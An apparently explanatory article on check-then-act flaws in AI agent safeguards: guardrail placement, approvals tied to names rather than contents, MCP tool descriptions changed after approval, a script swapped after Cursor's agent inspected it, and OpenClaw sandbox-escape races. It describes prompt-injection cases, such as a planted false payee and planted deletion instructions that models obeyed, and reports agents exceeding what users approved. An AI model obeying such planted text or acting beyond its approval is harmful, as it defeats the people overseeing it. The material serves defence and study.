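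The same override applies to other risks, including indirect injection. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, but a developer who adds one to the agent can lose a protection already set on the model. Even with the right settings, the checks on tool traffic work only if the tool supports them. Microsoft lists eight supported kinds of tools, including Bing search and browser automation, and warns that the controls have no effect on other tools.

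Microsoft's other design, the *Agent Control Specification*, is in public preview and can be used in agents built with any company's tools. It defines eight checkpoints: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down. At each one, the agent program sends a complete snapshot of the relevant information and gets back a decision, such as allow, deny or ask for approval. If the software that makes the decision fails, the decision defaults to deny.

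This design addresses both readings of the single-check fault, because the checkpoint before a model call can examine the whole context and the checkpoint after a tool call can examine the new item on its own. The software also stores no earlier verdicts that could affect later ones, so it avoids the remembered results that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. But the specification mainly defines when to make a decision. The developer still has to supply the rules and detectors, and the agent program has to request each decision and enforce it.

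The table shows where each design can place a check.

| What the check examines | OpenAI Agents SDK | AWS design | Microsoft Foundry | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | First agent only | Newest message in the sample code | Yes | Yes |
| Whole context before a model call | Through a separate filter | Bedrock Guardrails, on all or part of the prompt | No separate checkpoint | Yes |
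| Tool call before it runs | Function tools and some MCP tools | All tools or a chosen list | Supported tools, in preview | Yes |
| Tool result before the model reads it | Function tools and some MCP tools | All tools or a chosen list | Supported tools, in preview | Yes |
| Final output | Last agent only | Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the design has a place for the check. An agent may still have routes that bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which a model's decision to act can take effect, and worked out which ones a control could check from different positions.

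A basic gateway between the agent and its web-based tool servers covers only one of the 15, because agents can also run local programs or open network connections directly. The agent program's own permission system covers five. A control in the operating system's kernel could cover 13, but it would get details such as file names and network addresses, not message content. It could detect that an agent had opened an invoice, but not whether the invoice contained a planted instruction.

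The researchers ran 15 scripted actions on real deployments, including one that used a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. The results matched their predictions for the four routes the actions used. The kernel-level control they tested missed 8 of the 15 actions, which shows that a control can cover less than its position allows.

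Measuring coverage can show developers that their system checks fewer paths than they thought. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating-system design for controlling agents' tools, originally claimed complete mediation of 123 paths. A later test of the running system found 59 paths, of which 43 went through a check. The revised paper withdraws that claim and claims complete mediation for only two parts of the system, one of them MCP tools.

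### When the verdict comes too late

A guardrail can check the right item and return the right result, but still fail because the agent acted before the check finished. OpenAI's toolkit allows this by default, because it runs the input check in parallel with the agent. The problem is timing, since the guardrail does examine the user's message and the message hasn't changed.

Suppose the guardrail takes g seconds and the agent takes a seconds to reach its first tool call. In parallel mode, the verdict arrives before that call only if g is less than a. In blocking mode, the agent starts after the guardrail has finished, so its first tool call comes after g + a seconds. The user waits up to g seconds longer, but a rejected message can't trigger any tool calls.

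Guardrails often use a small, fast model, so even in parallel mode the verdict may usually arrive before the main model acts. But a busy server can slow the guardrail, and a faster main model leaves it less time. As with Dean and Hu's repeated file checks, the protection then depends on the outcome of a race. Blocking removes the race, and the delay it adds doesn't grow with the number of tool calls because the input check runs only once, at the start.

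The homework example in OpenAI's guide uses blocking, although OpenAI's JavaScript documentation gives parallel as the default. The right choice depends on what the agent can do. A late check result may waste little more than some computation if the agent only reads public pages, but if it can send emails or money, stopping the run doesn't undo what it has already done.

Some controls that wait for a person's approval have a similar fault. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in five open-source agent frameworks, a parallel action could go ahead while the agent was supposed to be waiting.

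Output guardrails have a more basic limit because they run after the agent has finished. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an output check that can block a reply even if an attack has already influenced the agent. This is useful when the reply itself would cause the harm, for example by revealing confidential information. But if the agent has already paid the wrong person, blocking the reply that confirms the payment doesn't recover the money.

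Developers may still prefer to check at the end because, as *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues, a guardrail after every tool call would make an agent noticeably slower. The paper's own guardrail judges the final reply together with the tool calls and results that led to it. This gives it more evidence than the first message or the reply alone, but the check comes too late to stop a payment made by one of those calls.

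Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint in Foundry adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes 200 tool calls, with a check before and after each, would spend 20 to 40 seconds on checks if they ran one after another. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the task would otherwise take and how much damage a bad tool call could do.

### The invoice with three checkpoints

Suppose the developer adds AWS's three checkpoints to the invoice assistant. The table follows the run up to the payment.

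| Step | Before the model or tool runs | After the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the assistant to pay the invoice | Check the 30-token request: pass | – |
| Assistant fetches the supplier's page | Check the web address: pass | Check the 6,000-token page: block if the detector finds the planted sentence |
| Assistant opens the invoice | Check the file's location: pass | Check the 2,000-token invoice: pass |
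| Assistant looks up the supplier | Check the search term: pass | Check the address-book entry: pass |
| Assistant reads its stored note | Check the request: pass | Check the note: pass |
| User says which account to pay from | Check the 20-token message: pass | – |
| Assistant calls the payment tool | Check the payee and amount: block if either breaks a rule | – |

The input check alone could not have stopped the false payment. This layout has two chances to stop it, one at the page and one at the payment. Based on Microsoft's estimate for Foundry, the 11 checks that run before any money moves would add about half a second to a second in total.

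If the detector finds the sentence on the page, AWS's sample code replaces the whole tool result with a short notice that a guardrail blocked it. The assistant never receives the false payee, but it also loses about 5,975 tokens of harmless text, perhaps including the link to the invoice. Foundry is stricter and stops the agent as soon as it detects an indirect attack in a tool result. Either way, anyone who can edit the page can stop the assistant from finishing its task, though this is much less harmful than paying the wrong person.

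If the detector misses the sentence, the payment check is the last chance to stop the transfer. A general content filter is unlikely to help, because a name, an account number and an amount contain nothing suspicious. AWS suggests rules tailored to each tool, including simple ones such as lists of allowed values. The rules could require that the payee's account is in the company's address book and that the total is under $500. The check should consult the address book directly, because the agent's context contains both the real payee and the false one.

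Both opportunities depend on the guardrails covering the tools involved. If they didn't cover the tool that fetched the page, only the payment check would remain. If they didn't cover the payment tool either, the result would be the same as with the original input check.

These rules also don't check whether the company owes the money. If the real supplier sends a $490 invoice for goods that never arrived, the payee is in the address book and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through unless someone who knows about the order has to approve it.

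## Approvals that outlast what was approved

A person's approval is also a check, and it can fail in the same ways as an automatic one. Suppose the invoice assistant asks the office worker for approval before using its payment tool, and the worker clicks "approve". Depending on how the software records that click, the approval could cover one payment or every payment the assistant ever makes.

| What the worker approves | What can change without a new prompt |
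|---|---|
| The payment tool's name | The program behind the name, its description, and the payee and amount |
| A version number | Anything the tool's maker changes without changing the number, and the payee and amount |
| The tool's exact description and settings | The code on the maker's server, and the payee and amount |
| One payment to one account | The code on the maker's server, and facts such as whether the goods arrived |
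| All payments from now on | Everything about the payment |

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. By the definitions used for ordinary software, the 12 are closest to missing checks and the 5 are outdated checks.

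Many agents run tools without asking for approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits that connect agents to MCP servers. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and only 7 always or nearly always asked. Some server developers had left out their own confirmation step because they expected the agent program to ask.

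Other servers require a confirmation setting that the model itself can switch on, so the setting adds no human check. In one test, Yao and colleagues planted instructions to delete a note. The instructions didn't mention the setting, but the tool's input format and refusal message did. Models that tried to obey often switched it on, and the deletion succeeded in 127 of 169 such attempts.

### Approving a name

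Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command that runs on the user's computer. In mid-2025, Cursor asked the user to approve each entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking.

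The three researchers work for Check Point, a security company, which called the flaw MCPoison. It resembles the Unix printing program's mistake with /tmp/X, because in both cases the name stayed the same while the contents changed. Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition was also easy to meet, because development teams share projects and anyone with permission to edit the shared copy could change an approved entry. The new command then ran with the user's permissions every time the user opened the project.

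Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor published little about what the fix changed. The advisory text reproduced in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the fixed version but doesn't explain the fix. According to Charikov and colleagues, the release notes didn't mention the flaw.

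In Check Point's own tests of version 1.3, any edit to an entry, even an added space, produced a new approval prompt, and the edited entry couldn't take effect until the user accepted it. Cursor evidently now compared the contents as well as the name, though the tests don't show whether it compares hashes or the full text.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The fix covers the configuration file on the user's computer, but an MCP tool's description comes from the server, which can change the description without changing that file.

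*MCP Security Notification*, published by the agent security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, warned that a malicious server could change a tool's description after a user had approved the tool, which some clients asked users to do at installation. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to the known problem of software packages that turn harmful after people have begun to trust them. Users might not have approved the full description even at installation, because clients typically showed them a simplified version while the model received the full text.

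In Microsoft's example of a finance team, the maker of a tool changes its description, but the tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. Unless the team has set up a new approval for such changes, the agent starts using the new text immediately. Version numbers may not help either. API Evangelist (2026) points out that rewording a description can change how every connected agent behaves without triggering the usual tests for incompatible changes, which check a tool's structure but not its prose.

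Under the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, a server's list of tools may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The client program doesn't have to tell the user about the notice. The notice also offers little protection against a malicious server, which can omit it.

The specification recommends that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before calling it, but it doesn't require a new approval when the tool's description changes. One proposal would make servers publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) listed the proposal as still open on 1 May, and Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026) for the July version doesn't include it. Even if it were adopted, the client would have to keep the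 hash of the tool the user approved, because a dishonest server could publish a new hash along with its new description.

*MCP-38*, a March 2026 survey of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. A user reported on Cursor's forum that when a server added a tool during a session and sent the proper notice, Cursor didn't act on the notice until the session restarted. The user found the same behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A changed description would probably also take effect only in the next session, but the delay wouldn't give the user a chance to refuse it.

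Separate security products can detect the change. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that looks for descriptions altered after approval, and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* compares each tool's description and input format with a stored fingerprint.

### The script Cursor inspected and the script it ran

Sometimes the agent itself gives the approval. *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (Lavi, 2026) describes a test by Arnica, which sells security tools for software developers. A user asked Cursor's agent to install a program from a website. The agent researched the program, downloaded its installation script, read it and concluded that it was safe. The agent then ran the website's installation command, which downloaded the script again and executed whatever the server sent.

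Arnica's server sent a harmless script the first time and a different one the second. The second script could read credentials stored in the developer's environment, and Arnica demonstrated this by sending itself the first three characters of an access token. As in kernel double-fetch bugs, the software checked one copy of the data and used another.

Cursor reviewed the report and classed it as out of scope. According to Lavi, Cursor's reason was that a user had to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted host. Lavi replied that real attacks would rarely be so obvious, because the instruction to install something could come from a compromised project, convincing documentation or an earlier prompt injection. Cursor's agent had refused to install the program in cruder versions of the test. Lavi took this to show that the agent wasn't merely following instructions and that the attack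 had bypassed a working safety assessment.

Cursor has a point, because installing an attacker's software is dangerous even if the agent runs exactly the script it read. The script can install a harmful program that the agent fails to recognise. One weaker model in Arnica's tests ran the command without inspecting anything, so users couldn't rely on the agent to inspect it.

Still, an agent that inspects a script should run the version it inspected. Lavi suggests executing the copy the agent has already downloaded, which takes almost no extra work, though the agent could still misjudge the script.

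### Binding an approval to its contents

Binding an approval means tying it to the exact content a person approved, so that it lapses if the content changes. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short, 256-bit fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that matches it.

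Binding takes five steps:

1. The software collects everything the approval should cover, such as the command that starts a server, or a tool's description and input format.
2. It shows this content to the person and asks for approval.
3. If the person agrees, it stores a hash of the content with the approval.
4. Before each use, it takes a copy of the current content, hashes the copy and compares the result with the stored hash.
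5. If the hashes match, it uses that copy. If they differ, it stops and asks again, ideally showing what changed.

If c₀ is the approved content, cₜ the content at the time of use and H the hash function, the software proceeds only if

H(cₜ) = H(c₀)

Using the copy matters because rereading the original after the comparison would reopen the gap. The display in the second step also matters because, as with a signed document, the hash fixes the data but not what the person saw on the screen.

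Software can bind an approval to a single tool call in the same way. In *Agenra* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, a reviewer can approve a single use of one operation with one exact set of arguments. If the worker approved a $480 payment to the supplier's account, the approval wouldn't cover $490, another account or a second payment of $480. The system uses up the approval even if the tool fails. This is inconvenient when the tool did nothing, but it prevents a double payment if the tool reports an error after sending the money.

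### What the hash leaves out

A hash covers only the data that goes into it. If the approved content is a web address and the server's owner changes what the server does, the address still has the same hash, so the software doesn't ask for approval again. Hashing the tool's description as well would catch a rewritten description, but not new code behind the same description. *MCP-38* lists changing the code this way as one form of rug pull, along with harmful updates to software the server depends on.

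A company that runs the server itself can also pin the version of the server's code, as Invariant Labs recommends. If someone else runs the server, the client can hash only what the server sends. Hashing each tool result would reveal very little, because results normally differ from one call to the next.

Local commands have a similar limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run the Python script setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. If someone edits the script, a hash of the command stays the same. The software could hash the script too, but that hash wouldn't cover any other files the script loads or code it downloads when it runs.

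When an approval covers more content, the user also has to be asked more often. In Cursor 1.3, even an added space triggers a prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether a file was tidied up or attacked, so the user has to judge that every time.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of this problem. A research vendor gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

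The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to repeated requests. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful.

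Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, called auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped 6 that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't accept everything it proposes, though some of those rejections must reflect disagreements about the work.

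Users also avoid the prompts by giving broader approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered every command for a programming language such as Python, and so allowed almost anything in practice. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

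Professional developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure rather than growing trust. This matters if software stops asking after a series of approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the user trusts.

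Yao and colleagues estimated the effects of prompting for approval more often. They paired destructive tools, such as those that delete files or send money, with 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval unless the tool's maker had labelled the tool read-only or non-destructive. But among tools that first looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs that led to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Many more prompts would then be about harmless actions, and the Anthropic study suggests that people would read them less carefully.

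Better approval prompts may help, but only if people use the information in them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested prompts that displayed an action's true effect beside the agent's own explanation. These prompts didn't protect a simulated approver that always relied on the explanation, but removing the explanation did. A real person wouldn't follow such a fixed rule, but may well find a fluent explanation easier to read than a list of the action's arguments.

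An automatic reviewer can also misjudge what an approval covers. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

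### Approvals saved for later

An approval can take hours or days if the right person is away. OpenAI's Agents SDK pauses the run when a tool call needs approval. The developer's program can then save the run's state, load it later, record the person's decision and continue from the same point. The example in OpenAI's *Human in the loop* saves the state to a file, which a different process may load.

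The saved state includes the pending tool call, so the model doesn't have to choose its action again. If the worker reviews a request to pay $480 to a certain account, the resumed run uses that same request. This avoids one kind of outdated approval, in which a person approves one call and the model then produces another.

The state doesn't contain the working agent, however, so the program that loads the state has to supply the agent again, including the code for its tools. According to OpenAI's JavaScript documentation, this should be the agent that started the run, but the developer may have updated its code in the meantime. A payment approved on Friday could go through Monday's version of the payment tool. To bind the approval to the code as well, the developer could save a hash or version of the tool with the state and ask for approval again if the tool no longer matches.

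A person can also choose to approve every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run. The English edition of *Human in the loop* explains that these decisions are part of the saved state and still apply when the run resumes. If the worker had chosen this option for the payment tool, the assistant could resume days later and pay a different account without asking, because the approval is tied to the tool's name rather than to a particular payment.

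Saved approvals also need a way to expire or be withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action check, when it makes the change, that the approval is still valid and matches the exact effect. In tests, protected services refused actions whose approval had lapsed after an earlier check passed. The service must also confirm that the facts behind the approval still hold, because someone may cancel the order or pay the invoice by other means during the pause.

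## Web pages, files and records that change before the agent acts

The facts behind a decision can change after an agent reads them and before it acts. Suppose the invoice assistant reads an invoice for $480, finds that it is under the $500 limit, and calls the payment tool to pay it in full. If the supplier raises the total to $520 before the payment goes through, the tool pays $520 even though the assistant checked only $480. This is as close as agents come to the classic TOCTOU flaw, because the invoice was checked but changed before it was paid.

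The gap between check and action is much longer for AI agents than for ordinary software. In 2005, Borisov and colleagues found that one check followed by opening a file on Linux took 3 microseconds. A browser agent's model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose its next action, according to *Atomicity for Agents*. A page can easily change in that time, even if nobody is trying to exploit the gap.

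Because tool results stay in the context, an agent may also rely on a value for much longer than one step. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, notes that the model keeps using the old value in later choices unless the agent program rereads the record or tells the model about the change.

### Changes between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong studied changes between one tool call and a later one. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. They removed the injection tasks and any task with fewer than two tool calls, since checking something and using it later takes at least two calls. The remaining 66 tasks make up their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench.

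AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. The researchers checked these sequences by hand and labelled a task as potentially vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks this way. This count shows how common the pattern is, but not how often agents go wrong, because most calendars don't change in the second or two between calls.

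Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. They think the effect was small because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

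The second defence is a monitor. GPT-4o reads all the tool descriptions and lists the pairs of tools that could form a check and a later use. The monitor then follows the agent's tool calls and stops the agent before it completes a listed pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. On a standard measure of detection, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it scored 0.62 and 0.57. It did badly because it used only the tool descriptions, whereas the people who labelled the tasks also considered the request and the plan.

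The third defence joins two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to read the first result before making the second call. In the simulated chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. The remaining gap is still over 20,000 times as long as the one on Linux, although the paper calls the joined tool atomic. To close the gap, the joined tool would also need something like a lock or a conditional write.

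Joining tools also works only if ordinary code can make the decision between reading and acting. For example, a single tool can read an invoice and pay it if the total is under $500. But if the model has to judge whether the invoice looks genuine, it needs to see the invoice before the payment, which again leaves time for the invoice to change.

With all three defences combined, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about 8 runs to 5 across the 66 tasks. The main text has no explanation for why the 12% is so far below the share of tasks with vulnerable plans, which was 83% (55 tasks). Perhaps the 12% counts only the runs in which the monitor detected something, since 14% of 55 is also about 8. If so, we can learn little from the fall to 8% about the vulnerable runs that the monitor missed.

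### Changes between looking and clicking

*Atomicity for Agents* covers a narrower gap, within a single step of a browser agent. The agent captures the page, the model chooses an action, and the agent performs it on the page as it is by then. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks, s₂ its state when the agent acts, and a the action. The paper defines a vulnerability as

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

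where Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. In other words, the same action has a different target by the time the agent performs it.

In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if the price is at most $600. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is deciding to buy. The agent then clicks the button as planned, which now buys a $700 ticket. The test is somewhat harsh because the next page doesn't show the new price. A shop that displays the total again before payment would give the agent another chance to notice the change.

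A page can change before an agent acts because browsers have no general way for an outside program to pause the page while the agent selects its next action. Ordinary websites change constantly, even without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the place where the agent was about to click.

The researchers tested 10 open-source agents on DynWeb, a benchmark of nine purpose-built pages, and on five real websites. They divided the changes into three kinds.

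| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Three agents | Other seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement takes the place of the item the agent wants | 5 | Resisted all | Failed all |
| Data | The ticket price rises from $500 to $700 | 7 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Expiring state | A one-time login code runs out | 2 | Failed all | Failed all |

The three agents that resisted layout changes use the page's structure to choose a button, so they click the same button even if it has moved. If the button is gone, the click usually fails harmlessly. An agent that clicks at a screen position hits whatever is there. Midscene, one of the seven agents, reads the page's structure but still clicks by position, and it failed every layout test.

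A reference to a page element works much like a file handle. It keeps the agent on the right button, but someone can still change the price beside it. Expiring codes are a less clear example of a check-then-act gap, since the action doesn't go to a new target. The server rejects the expired code, and a slow agent may keep requesting new codes and missing the deadline.

Some of the failures in these tests would not matter in practice. In two of the real-website cases, the agent had to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin, and failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. These prices change every few seconds, so an agent that thinks for ten seconds will often be slightly out of date. Buying a ticket for $100 more than the user's limit is a more serious mistake.

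### Checking the page just before acting

In the paper's fix, the agent program monitors the page while the model chooses an action. The program records added or removed elements, altered text, changes in size, and changes to important attributes such as a link's destination. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Just before acting, it checks the record and performs the action if nothing relevant has changed. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

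The researchers added the fix to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the fault occurred even once. All 14 cases failed without the fix and none failed with it. The fix added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

Adding a warning to the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The model still chose its action from an old view of the page, and being careful does not let it detect a change that happens after the agent last checked.

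These results measure whether the fault occurred, not whether the agent finished its task. In the login test, for example, cancelling the attempt to submit an expired code avoids the fault, but the user still isn't logged in.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains, because the browser treats the last check and the click as separate commands. The paper gives a simple estimate of the risk. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of L seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who can't tell when the model will finish then succeeds with probability at most

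w / L

as long as w is shorter than L. With a range of 5 seconds, that is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the attack succeeded 2 and 3 times.

That is a low risk for one visit, but at the same rate the attack would succeed against 20 or 30 of 10,000 such agents visiting the page. The estimate also depends on the attacker being unable to observe the agent's timing. Dean and Hu's repeated file checks looked safe under similar assumptions until an attack that used better information appeared.

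The more immediate drawback is needless pauses. The fix reacts to changes anywhere on the page that might affect the action, and advertisements and widgets update all the time. On a busy news site, it could repeatedly interrupt the agent over an advertisement unrelated to the task. If every interruption asked the user for a decision, the user would probably develop approval fatigue.

The paper therefore proposes a new browser operation. The agent would submit an action with a precondition, such as the identity of the button, its position, or a digest of the relevant parts of the page. The browser would act only if the precondition still held, and otherwise return a failure so the agent could look again. This combines the check and the action into one step, like a conditional write in a database. A refreshed advertisement elsewhere on the page wouldn't block the action unless the precondition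 covered it.

Even this would cover only changes that the browser can detect. If a shop raises the price on its server without updating the page, the button and the displayed price stay the same, so the precondition still holds. To rule out a $700 purchase, the shop would have to accept the user's $600 limit as part of the order and enforce it when it charges them.

### Planted text that stays the same

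Neither study tests prompt injection. Lilienthal and Hong removed AgentDojo's injection tasks, and the attacker in *Atomicity for Agents* changes pages but doesn't plant instructions for the model. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would obey a planted instruction, or how many such attacks their defences would stop.

The sentence naming a false payee is on the supplier's page when the assistant reads it and is still there when the assistant pays. Because the page hasn't changed, s₁ = s₂ and there is no vulnerability under the paper's definition. Validation just before the action would find an empty record and let the payment through. Joining the reading and paying tools would also let it through, only sooner.

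An attacker could also add the sentence while the model is choosing an action. Validation would detect the change and cancel that action, but the agent would encounter the sentence the next time it read the page. It cannot tell whether new text is an instruction.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* also separates the two problems. It classifies both TOCTOU studies under authorisation that a system checks once and trusts forever, and attributes injection to the lack of a boundary between data and instructions. Tool descriptions altered after approval can involve both problems, and the review suggests that checking them again just before use could help there too.

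The studies support checking immediately before a consequential action, when the check can use current facts. Whether the check helps against injection depends on what it looks for. The address-book rule, for example, would stop the false payment even though the page never changed.

### An old file fault in OpenClaw

A race can still be one step in an attack that starts with a prompt injection. The open-source AI assistant OpenClaw can run an agent's code in a sandbox, which is meant to limit the files the code can reach. In 2026, the security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw, two of which were TOCTOU races in the sandbox's file handling. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery*, an attacker first needs to run code inside the sandbox, which a prompt injection or a malicious plugin could make possible.

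The races worked the same way as the printing program's /tmp/X flaw. OpenClaw's sandbox was supposed to keep file operations inside one folder, but between the check and the operation, someone could swap in a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. CVE-2026-44113 could let code in the sandbox read files outside the folder, and CVE-2026-44112 could let it write there. Both flaws affected versions up to 2026.4.21 and were fixed in 2026.4.22.

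OpenClaw's fix is the first standard repair for the Unix flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, OpenClaw now opens a file before checking it, and refuses to follow links if the operating system supports refusing them. It then uses the file handle to confirm that the opened file is inside the permitted folder before returning any data. On systems where the handle doesn't reveal the file's location, it uses a slower check of each folder in the path.

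A write needs a somewhat different check, because the file may not exist yet. According to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), OpenClaw now works out the real destination, rejects unsafe links in the path, and uses write functions restricted to the permitted folder.

Severity scores for the write flaw differ widely. NVD's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 6.0 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gave 9.6 in May, and OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gave 8.4 by July. VulnCheck rated the attack as complex and dependent on particular conditions, whereas the 8.4 score is based on a simple attack and also counts damage beyond the sandbox.

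### Records that change during a task

A company's own records can change during a task for ordinary reasons. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how recent models cope with these changes, with no attacker involved.

In their first task, an agent uses email, a calendar and a clinic's website to book a suitable appointment. The website shows the location of a session. After the agent has seen it and started booking, the location changes without any announcement. In the second task, the agent approves an insurance claim. The correct amount is

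approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

where the deductible is the part the customer pays. Suppose the claim is $1,200, the deductible is $200, and the limit falls from $1,500 to $800 after the agent has read it. The correct amount is now $800, but an agent that relies on the old limit approves $1,000.

In both tasks the agent could have gone back to the original record at any time. The table shows how many runs succeeded with different information on the final screen.

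| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | – |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |

Opus 5 checked the insurance limit again without prompting, but it almost never caught the change of location in the clinic task, even when given a reminder and a link. The two tasks differ in too many ways to explain why. A developer who had tested only one of them would have misjudged how reliable the model was.

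In the clinic task, displaying the current value worked far better than the reminder, and that result held up after correction for multiple tests. The improvement for Sonnet 5 was large but did not hold up after the correction.

A developer can easily have the software fetch the latest record just before the decision and add it to the context, so the model doesn't have to determine whether anything has changed. The record can still change in the seconds the model takes to decide, so a system that moves money also needs to check the record when it carries out the action.

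### Which changes should stop an action

Databases can refuse a write if the record's version number has changed since the program read it. This check catches every change to the record, including ones that don't matter.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares this version check with one that tests a stated condition. The researchers used 16 operations from running computer systems, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. For each operation, they introduced harmful and harmless changes just before the action. For example, an agent wants to put a dataset into use because it has passed validation. The action becomes unsafe if the data then fails a new validation, but remains safe if someone adds an audit note. Both changes raise the version number.

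Without a check, every harmful change led to an unsafe action. The version check and the stated condition both prevented all of these actions, but the version check also blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless, while the condition blocked none. A broader check, which looked for any change to the system, blocked every harmless case.

The 80% figure depends on the benchmark's mix of cases. The record changed in 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless cases, and the version check blocked all of those and none of the other 320. In a system where people rarely make unimportant edits to records, the check would block a much smaller share of harmless cases.

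Stated conditions only cover hazards that someone has thought of. The researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the condition-based check missed all five. The version check caught the three that altered the record itself but missed the two that involved information stored elsewhere. The same would happen with the invoice assistant, as this illustrative table shows.

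| Change after the assistant reads the invoice | Should it still pay? | Version check on the invoice | Condition: total under $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier adds a delivery note | Yes | Blocks | Pays |
| Supplier raises the total to $520 | No | Blocks | Blocks |
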